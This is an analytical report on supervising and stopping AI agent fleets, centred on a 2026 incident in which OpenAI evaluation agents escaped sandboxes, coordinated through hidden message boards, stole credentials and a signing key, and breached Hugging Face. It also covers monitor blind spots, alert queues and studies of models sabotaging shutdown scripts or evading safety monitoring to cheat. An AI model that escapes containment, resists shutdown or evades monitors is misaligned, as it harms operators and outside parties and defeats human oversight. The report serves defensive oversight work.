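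Failures are hard to attribute partly because they do not always have a single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows experts to disagree, because their judgement depends on how they think the agents should have solved the task. Naagarajan and Streif used reruns to check 596 failures and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11%). In most of the others, the agent had given up, so they used the point where it gave up as the label.

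Labels of this kind can make a method look better than it is. On three of the test sets, a rule that always named the last step was correct between 67% and 96% of the time without reading the run, and none of the methods tested on those sets did better. But several published methods clearly beat such simple rules on other data, so a high score can still reflect real skill.

Researchers can obtain reliable labels by creating errors deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that researchers produced by inserting an error into a successful run. They kept only the runs that failed because of the error, so the cause of each failure is known. However, the inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

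The July incident may not have had a decisive step either. Without the post that founded the main board, agents might still have found each other on the earlier board, and they would still have had impossible tasks and a writable package store. When no step is decisive, the operator may learn more by changing a shared condition and rerunning the agents than by searching for the first agent to deviate.

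### When the monitor shares the agents' faults

Many monitors are language models and can make the same mistakes as the agents they watch. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested models that judged coding work and tool use. The models missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared in their own earlier turns than when a user presented the same actions in a new conversation. Telling a model that an action was its own did not by itself cause the bias.

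An operator can reduce a monitor's bias in judging its own actions by giving it each action in a fresh conversation. The operator should also test the monitor in the setup it will use in practice. Developers often test monitors on prepared examples, which can hide this bias because the monitor did not produce those actions.

Checking an action in a fresh conversation does not help if the model would misjudge it in any context. Using a monitor from another developer may help, but probably less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together.

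If two monitors each miss a share m of deviations and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If two monitors each miss 10% of deviations and their misses are independent, only 1% of deviations get past both. With a correlation of 0.77, 7.9% get past both, so the second monitor catches only about a fifth of what the first misses. The 0.77 comes from forecasts by older models, so the correlation between monitors could be quite different.

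Other research suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Question difficulty explains little of this trend.

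After the July attack, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several controls that work independently. Two language models that read the same trajectory may not be independent enough, even if they come from different companies. A count of the agents that write to an unregistered folder is more independent, because it does not require a model to recognise that the messages are harmful. This check can still fail if the logs are incomplete or the baseline is wrong.

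## How alerts become decisions and how many agents people can supervise

Between late May and July 19, 2026, people or security tools at OpenAI noticed unauthorised activity by agents four times. Only the fourth led the company to discover the attack on Hugging Face. The first three times, staff had evidence of the activity, but the work continued or soon resumed, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

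### Four warnings

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the first message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it told anyone. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew from then on that its models were reaching the open internet. But the leaders who dealt with the outage in July were unaware of the board. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, so the team may have had no clear rule about whom to inform.

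A wider search at that point might have turned up more. On May 26, agents in an unrelated experiment used logins they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July attack, but its agents were already writing to Hugging Face's platform without permission more than six weeks before they broke into the company's servers.

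The responders on June 27 knew much more. They had traced a port sweep to the ExploitGym evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The sweep may have looked like part of the task, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning, and readers would want it most for this decision.

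The responders apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the package store the evening before and had created two accounts with those rights. If the staff had stopped the evaluation on June 27, they would have done so before agents first ran their own commands in the store on June 29.

The third warning was hard to overlook because the store stopped working late on July 4. After an alert the next day, responders found added programs and an unauthorised account, and concluded that someone had taken administrator-level control. They repaired the software quickly and competently, putting a rebuilt store online about five and a half hours after opening a security incident, and reported the flaw to the store's developer.

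The leaders in charge repaired the store and let the evaluations resume without knowing about the board, which responders had identified eight days earlier.

OpenAI says that clearing the message board was a side effect of the rebuild. Two earlier accounts, from early August, suggest that the company closed it on purpose. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI deleted the board, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, writes that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down. OpenAI's later account is probably the better one, because it is more detailed and less flattering to the company. It also explains why nobody seems to have watched for a replacement.

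Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, to ask as a customer whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The fourth warning came at 12:03 on July 19, when a security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests. This alert appeared no more alarming than the one on June 27, but this time the responders kept investigating until they had compared their findings with Hugging Face's.

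Even when an alert leads to the right decision, agents continue to act until someone makes that decision. Staff began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

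OpenAI may also have had an earlier warning from its own staff. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that no extra security followed comes from the unnamed employees.

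If the report is accurate, the lack of monitoring was partly a choice managers made under time pressure. No outside investigator has settled the matter. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work, so the public record of who decided what comes mainly from the company itself.

### Making a pause the default

In June, the on-call staff had to find a reason to stop the evaluation. The rules that OpenAI described in August reverse that default for the most serious alerts, so responders must now justify letting an experiment continue.

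OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags suspicious activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

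The reasoning behind such a rule can be put as an inequality. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would then prevent, and C the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in lost work and a real deviation would do $4 million of damage. Pausing then makes sense whenever the probability that the deviation is real exceeds 0.5%, so a responder who waits until an alert is more likely true than false will wait far too long. The rule covers only grave alerts because the threshold rises as the possible damage falls. If the possible damage is $40,000, the threshold is 50%, and an operator that paused for every doubtful alert would get little research done.

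The rule might have changed the decision of June 27. The port sweep was real, and the responders knew that agents were using the store in ways nobody had intended. If someone had classed the alert as severe, the responders could hardly have shown it to be false. But a responder who regards scanning as normal in a hacking test might still call the alert a false positive, even though every detail in it is correct.

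The June 27 alert also came from a network security tool, while the 30-minute rule applies to the newer monitors. In August, OpenAI was still developing a list of triggers to address both difficulties. The list is meant to include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and to cover security signals as well as model behaviour. The company also plans to specify who may pause an experiment, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

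An alert cannot go out until a monitor has read the activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that one of OpenAI's main monitors reads training runs only at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With 30 minutes until the check, 30 until the notification and 30 for the decision, an agent could continue for 90 minutes even if everybody met the targets.

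A ninety-minute response would have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to go from first stealing data to controlling several groups of machines. It would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database or publishing a secret, which takes seconds. OpenAI eventually wants to shut agents down without a human decision in severe cases.

A laboratory can make some decisions more slowly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks how often monitors flag a model during training and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue or change the run. Each flag may be too minor to page anyone about, but a steady rise can show that training is teaching the model a bad habit. Larger decisions require a formal review. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before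 it moves from research to internal use and again before its release. An internal advisory group may examine the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

### What the replay of the July attack can show

OpenAI later gave figures to support its claim that the new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, an alert went out about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach.

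OpenAI ran this test itself and has published no independent validation. OpenAI had adjusted the monitors with the July attack in mind, so a good result was to be expected.

It is also unclear which escape OpenAI counts the 30 hours from. The first internal data left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on July 11, and 30 hours earlier it was late evening on July 9. The agents had regained internet access almost two days before that, just after midnight on July 8. OpenAI probably counts from the night of July 9, when an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox got past the network controls. If so, the alert would have come more than a day after the second message board opened, but still early enough to prevent the attack.

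An alert can prevent harm only if someone acts on it, and a replay cannot test whether anyone would. In June, OpenAI's staff had an alert, a correct diagnosis and two weeks to act. Whether they would have stopped the evaluation on July 9 depends on the new rules and on how tired, busy or sceptical the people on duty were.

The September case, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, is better evidence because people had to respond. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But there was only one alert, and the reviewer had time for it.

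### A queue of alerts

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he did not know why leading laboratories failed to do it. Software can do most of the reading, but the difficulty begins when it passes cases on to people.

In the earlier example, 30,000 agents with hourly reviews produce 720 false alerts a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the alerts take 120 hours of work a day, enough to keep five people busy around the clock. With 40-hour weeks, keeping five people on duty at all times requires 21 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

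Five people would still not be enough. Alerts arrive irregularly, and when five people have exactly five people's work, any time they lose in a quiet spell is gone while every busy spell adds to the backlog. The backlog then tends to grow without limit. The operator needs spare capacity, and queueing theory shows how much. If c people can each handle μ alerts an hour and λ alerts arrive per hour, the average wait before someone opens an alert is

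W = P / (c × μ − λ),

where P is the probability that an alert finds everyone busy. The term in brackets is the spare capacity. As it approaches zero, the wait goes towards infinity. The results below are for six people who handle six alerts an hour each, on the standard assumption that both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random.

| Alerts per day | Share of capacity in use | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 30 minutes |
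|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 83% | 6 minutes | 3% |
| 792 | 92% | 16 minutes | 17% |
| 828 | 96% | 35 minutes | 42% |
| 864 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Increasing the number of alerts by 15%, from 720 to 828, makes the average wait six times as long. A manager who sees six people coping well with 720 alerts may not expect a slightly larger fleet to overwhelm them. Two in five alerts would then wait at least 30 minutes before anyone looked at them, which would use up all the time that a 30-minute rule allows.

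The formula also assumes that alerts are independent, which is false when many agents deviate together. Suppose 300 agents start to misbehave within a few minutes and each triggers an alert. The six people can handle 36 alerts an hour, but 30 of those are the usual load, so they need 50 hours to clear the extra 300. If they work through the queue in order, a serious alert that arrives after the 300 waits more than eight hours.

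Sorting alerts by severity shortens the wait for the most serious cases, but grouping them helps even more. If the software detects that the 300 alerts concern the same behaviour, it can present them as one case with 300 examples. This reduces the work to perhaps an hour and shows the responder the most important fact, that 300 agents are involved.

### Letting software decide what people see

OpenAI handles the volume by having layered monitors filter cases before people see them. The investigative agent can read the full record and run code to check what happened. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the trajectory with network logs and then decides whether to alert a person.

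This can greatly reduce the human workload. In March 2026, LLMBase, a website about language models, summarised the results of an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents. Over the monitoring period, about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity that people had to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or a month of one employee's time. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through formal channels. This is encouraging but doesn't establish its recall, because employees report only what they notice.

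To catch real cases that the first stage discards, OpenAI forwards a random 5% of the activity that its activation probes have passed as harmless. The sample is weak protection against one deviating agent, which it misses 95% of the time. It is much stronger against a fleet. If the probes overlook 100 agents that deviate in the same way, and each contributes one item, the probability that at least one reaches the next stage is

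1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The reviewer at the next stage still has to recognise the behaviour. NDTV Profit also reports that major training runs and internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, so the sample matters mainly for other activity.

### Fan-out: how many machines one person can run

Besides answering alerts, people who supervise agents give them new tasks, answer their questions and correct their work. Researchers who study how people control robots use a measure of supervision called fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can keep working at an acceptable level.

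It depends on two durations. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person needs to get it ready for the next such period. One robot occupies the person for IT out of every NT + IT minutes, so the number of robots that fit into a full schedule is

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

If each agent works for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 55/5 + 1 = 12. While the person attends to one agent, the other eleven work alone.

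Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured how many simulated robots one person could effectively guide through a maze in search of targets. When the robots drove towards their goal until something blocked them, a person could make use of only about one and a half at a time. When the robots planned their own way around obstacles, the figure rose to about five because they needed help less often.

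The formula gives an upper limit, because it leaves out the time a person needs to remember what a machine was doing. If this takes two minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 12 to just under nine (55/7 + 1). Machines also wait when the person is busy elsewhere or has not noticed that they need help.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) measured such delays in a simulation with several drones. Including them lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, and the largest delays occurred when people had lost track of the situation. In a highly automated version, where the person had to step in only for exceptions, the prediction still fell by 36%. Most monitoring of AI agents also works by exception, so the 36% figure is more relevant here and would reduce the fan-out of 12 to about eight.

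At eight agents per person, a fleet of 30,000 would need 3,750 supervisors on duty at all times. If an operator wanted to use only 50, each would supervise 600 agents. With five minutes of attention per agent, the formula then requires a neglect time of 599 × 5 minutes, or about 50 hours, so each agent would have to behave acceptably for about two days between checks.

Some agents can already work that long, but neglect time is hard to measure for software that may deviate from its instructions. In the robot experiments, performance declined visibly when a robot got stuck. A July agent that had abandoned its task to attack Hugging Face still appeared, by most outward signs, to be working. If "acceptable" includes staying within the instructions, nobody knows an agent's neglect time until someone has checked what it did. The agents also have to be independent, because requests for help from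 600 agents on the same faulty task won't be spread over 50 hours.

### When people stop checking

Even a supervisor with time to spare may check a machine less once it has proved reliable, and miss its failures as a result. This tendency is called automation complacency.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitoring system. Participants in a simple flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and monitor engine gauges. The automatic system also monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and participants had to catch those it missed. They caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures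 well in both conditions.

People were able to monitor the machine, but they shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is reasonable until the machine fails. In a later review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it.

These experiments were short and used gauges, which are simpler to monitor than an agent's reasoning. Evidence from coding agents is mixed. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Approving fewer steps could be a sign of complacency, but experienced users seem to have moved from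 approving every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of limited attention.

Reviewers can trust a monitor too much when it raises no alerts, and they can also come to dismiss its alerts too readily when most are false. If fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right over 99% of the time. After a few weeks of this, the reviewer may give a real alert the same two-minute glance as the rest.

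An operator can estimate how many deviations reviewers miss by mixing known ones into the queue without telling the reviewers. If they catch 15 of 20, their recall is around 75%, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The test cases may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. Reviewing these cases takes time, so a team near full load can handle only a few.

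### Waymo's cars in a power failure

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but they can ask remote staff a question when a situation is unclear. The staff answer without steering the car. After a power failure, Waymo explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the failure. But the cars sometimes asked for confirmation first, and the power failure caused a surge in these requests that created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

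The power failure was a common cause that made many cars send a normally rare request at the same time, and none of them had to malfunction for this to happen. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for around 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. That ratio works well as long as the cars need help at different times.

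Such an arrangement can fail quickly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 900 cars each ask a question every three hours and that an answer takes one minute. Five questions arrive per minute, so ten assistants are busy only half the time. If a power failure then makes each moving car ask every 30 minutes, 30 questions arrive in the first minute and the assistants answer ten. After ten minutes about 170 cars are waiting. The number climbs towards 600, when the 300 cars still moving ask only ten questions per minute and the assistants can keep up.

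Stopping to ask is a sensible rule for one car, but in a fleet it can block traffic across a city because the cars compete for the same few people. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. After the power failure, it announced a software update that would tell the cars about a regional outage so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. The cars would then ask less often, which raises their neglect time but gives up some of the human checks.

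## Stopping a fleet and restarting it

A decision to stop an agent has no effect if the controls fail. When OpenAI's monitor flagged the model that had contacted an outside chatbot on September 20, 2026, the run should have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

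In that case the staff knew which run to cancel. A fleet is harder to stop because its agents may hold stolen logins, have programs running on other machines, and have left notes for agents that have not started yet.

### The parts of a stop

| Step | What it achieves | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| End the agents' processes | The agents take no further actions | Programs they started elsewhere, and work they passed on |
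| Withdraw credentials | Known logins stop working | Unknown logins, and keys that can produce new ones |
| Cut network routes | Agents cannot reach outside systems | Activity inside the boundary, and programs already outside it |
| Remove what agents left behind | Later agents cannot use it | Material on outside services, and habits from training |
| Prevent relaunch | Nobody can start the same job again | The same task under another name |
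| Lock the model's weights | Nobody can start new copies of the model | Copies already running, and models derived from it |
| Check that activity has ceased | The operator learns whether the other steps worked | Anything that is quiet or outside the logs |

Software that an agent installs can keep running after the agent is stopped. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent installed a script on the company's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The script could run without the agent, and any other agent that could write to the dataset could have given it commands.

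Withdrawing an agent's credentials may not stop it if it has copied a signing key, which a service uses to mark login tokens as genuine. With the key, the agent can make itself a new administrator login each time the operator deletes the old one. To prevent this, the operator has to replace the key, which also logs out legitimate users.

Ending a process destroys whatever the agent held in memory, which investigators may need. Cutting the network first preserves this evidence but leaves the agent running inside the boundary. If outsiders are at risk, it usually makes sense to block network routes and new launches first, because the operator can do both without finding every agent.

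Changes that agents leave behind can make a restart dangerous. In July, agents replaced a trusted program in the package store's cache with a version they controlled. If OpenAI had restarted a machine that used this program, the machine could have fetched and run the replacement automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

The last step, checking, is easy to cut short because a stopped fleet and a quiet one look the same. Suppose a forgotten copy of a model receives requests at random, on average once every T days. The probability that it receives none while the operator watches for w days is

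P = e^(−w/T).

If a copy makes one request a day on average, the operator has a 37% chance of missing it after watching for one day and a 5% chance after three. If it makes one request a week, reaching 5% takes three weeks. The operator can find such a copy sooner by checking which machines have the model loaded, even if nobody is using it. The operator should also use records that the agents could not reach. The July agents had read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a lack of alerts from that tool would have been weak evidence on its own that the agents had stopped.

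### How much to stop

An operator can stop one agent, every agent on a type of task, every copy of a model, or the whole fleet.

| What the operator stops | Speed | Work lost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Seconds, once someone has identified it | One run | Low if other agents share the cause or have read its messages |
| One type of task | Minutes, if every job carries a label | All runs of the task, including harmless ones | High for a faulty task, low if the behaviour has spread to other work |
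| One model | Minutes to days, depending on how complete the list of copies is | Everything that uses the model | High for a trained habit, low if agents on other models can use what was left behind |
| The whole fleet | Minutes with a central control, otherwise hours or more | Everything, possibly including the monitors | Highest for running agents, but no protection against programs outside the fleet |

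Stopping agents one at a time is too slow when many deviate together. If a responder needs two minutes to find and end each agent, 700 agents take more than 23 hours, and others can join in the meantime. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of task. Its central register, Control Room, followed in November and can stop AI work in about 35 seconds, according to Raj.

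A wider stop is worth its cost if the deviation may extend beyond the narrower one. Let q be the probability that it does, H the harm that the remaining agents could do, and C the cost of each stop. The operator should choose the wider stop when

q × H > C(wide) − C(narrow).

Suppose stopping one type of task costs $30,000 in lost work and stopping the fleet costs $900,000. If the remaining agents could do $10 million of damage, the operator should stop the fleet whenever the probability q that they will do so is above 8.7%. The operator will rarely know q in the first hour, but it should quickly raise its estimate if, for example, agents on different tasks are exchanging messages or the same behaviour appears on two models.

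Saving each agent's progress before a stop reduces the amount of work lost, but an agent that resumes with its old context also keeps its old plan. If several agents deviated together, the operator may have to discard the saved work of every agent that read the messages involved.

Stopping the whole fleet can also disable the defence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. If the defending agents run on the model the operator has to lock, they stop too. An operator therefore needs some monitors that run on a different model, or simple tools people can use without any model.

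### The July shutdown

When OpenAI repaired the package store on July 5 and 6, it took several steps that would also be part of stopping a fleet, such as withdrawing the agents' credentials and blocking the flaw that had given them administrator rights. But the responders were repairing a service and had not decided to stop the agents.

Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online, agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software. Soon afterward, on July 9, agents replaced the withdrawn credentials with new access tokens, which they obtained from the store without logging in. Each token was valid for a year. The agents tried to use this access to gain administrator rights, but failed at first.

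On July 13, agents stole the store's signing key and used it to make themselves administrators. They left key material and the code for forging logins in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without a password. On July 19, agents on a different model used this material to regain administrator rights. They then took control of the cluster of machines around the store and opened connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

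These agents ran on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model, but its final stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour, were different. Shutting down only the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have stopped them. Deleting the leftover files and replacing the key would have closed this route for agents on any model.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on July 19. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 remained until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after the stop began.

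In the first hours of July 20, responders ended six agent-created pods, which are groups of programs that cluster software runs together. The responders also disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, in the package store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. To prevent a relaunch, OpenAI made ExploitGym fail whenever anyone tried to start it and removed it from the list of available evaluations.

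The company first blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research sandboxes, and later removed the package store from that environment. It reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Rebuilding took much more work than deleting accounts, but agents with administrator rights could have made changes that nobody had found yet.

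Agents had stored some payloads and stolen credentials outside OpenAI's systems, in a customer's account at another company's storage service, so OpenAI had to preserve the public files as evidence and then have them removed.

Stopping the models took longer than stopping the evaluation. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work on the family of research models and locked the weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run a model. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. A derived model can inherit the original's behavior, so stopping only the original may not solve the problem.

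On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day, staff found another checkpoint from the same family still running and shut it down. Checkpoints are saved versions of a model, and training produces many. The statement may have been accurate, since it referred to a single model, but readers could easily have concluded that the shutdown was complete.

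The checkpoint had little traffic, which is probably why nobody noticed it for six days after the family was supposed to be off. OpenAI does not link the checkpoint to any harm. The company later moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and started replacing the encryption keys.

### Rehearsing a stop

An operator can look for such gaps before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to all systems and stopped all activity. The article recommends giving agents no access until they pass the drill. It also distinguishes the model from the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. A model may agree to stop while its harness still lets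 it act, so the drill has to test the agent's access directly.

In a useful drill, the operator would interrupt agents during realistic work and record when each took its last action. Staff would then try every credential the agents had held, look for programs they had started elsewhere, and check again a few days later. Finally, they would launch new agents in the same environment to see whether these resume the old work.

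The drill has to include groups of agents because agents can replace each other. In July, one agent uploaded a backup when a teammate fell silent, and the group used regular signals to tell when a sandbox had restarted. These were reasonable ways to keep a project running, but they could also have undone a stop that reached only some of the agents.

Larger groups are also harder to stop. If a stop has a 99% chance of working on each agent, a test on one agent will almost always succeed. With 700 agents, about seven would keep running on average, and the chance that all 700 stop is 0.99^700, or about 0.09%. This assumes that failures are independent. If they share a cause, such as a broken command, either every agent or none may stop in a drill.

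Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox before an evaluation, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. It checks whether the sandbox holds and whether the model stops when told to, although a model that stops in a supervised test may behave differently hours into a difficult task.

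### Whether models accept a shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether a model would allow a shutdown that would interrupt its task. The model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown or alter the script that performed it.

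In an early round of tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged it in 7 of 100. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. The models differed widely, but some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the model that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting in their tests. On this view, the models were trying to complete a task and had no wish to survive.

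The objection weakens the claim about motives, but it is less reassuring for an operator, because agents often receive conflicting instructions. The Palisade researchers also found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where operators usually put their standing rules.

The experiment was also artificial because the model could reach the shutdown script. A laboratory normally ends a process from outside, so the model's compliance matters only if the stop relies on a message to the agent or if the agent can alter the controls. The second condition is plausible. On July 19, less than an hour before responders began to stop the evaluation, agents replaced some of the programs that ran their test environment with their own. They were apparently trying to capture the flag, which one of them did at 17:34, but they could have used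 the same access to interfere with a stop.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct because it does not come from tests of an order to shut down. OpenAI observed that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a limit of their sandbox, while its new long-running model often kept trying. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model in 80 flawed environments, and the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in its simulated cybersecurity tests. Both companies' results suggest that persistence, which makes an agent useful, can also make it less likely to stop at a barrier. An operator is therefore safer if it can stop an agent without the agent's cooperation.

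### What the laboratories paused in 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for days or weeks while they changed their safeguards.

| Pause | What had to happen before a restart | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs of its best models that could execute code or reach the internet, from July | Each type of work had to meet new security rules | Some had resumed by August 18, but many runs involving Astra had not |
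| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Over by August 18 |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Better evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI: frontier training, after September 20 | Stronger containment | Resumed on October 1 without live internet access |
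| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Real-time blocking and stronger isolation inside the company, and new rules for outside testers | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic: high-risk training environments, for several weeks | A new classifier, and for some environments a review by people | Mostly resumed by August 31 |

The restart date for the largest run comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

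OpenAI paused parts of its AI development in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that level, even if the company never releases it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before done this over safety concerns. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

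Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two companies therefore responded more similarly than Anthropic had suggested.

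OpenAI decided on restarts one type of work at a time and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It required the new monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. Restarting in stages restores useful work sooner than a single restart date would, but someone has to track which rules apply to which runs. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the new rules require.

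Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to look for evidence of alignment. How much these can show depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction p of runs deviate, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deviation is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

In AISI's tests, 21% of the Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions, so 13 runs would have given about a 95% chance of seeing one. In Anthropic's review, one run in about 23,500 involved a break-in, so the same chance of seeing one would have required about 70,000 runs. A small trial can therefore rule out a common fault but not a rare one. A larger model may also behave differently from the smaller ones in the trial.

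Anthropic's conditions for outside testers address the causes of its own incidents. Before every evaluation, testers must check that the sandbox is sealed and confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt should instruct the model not to access the internet rather than state that it has no access, which can be false.

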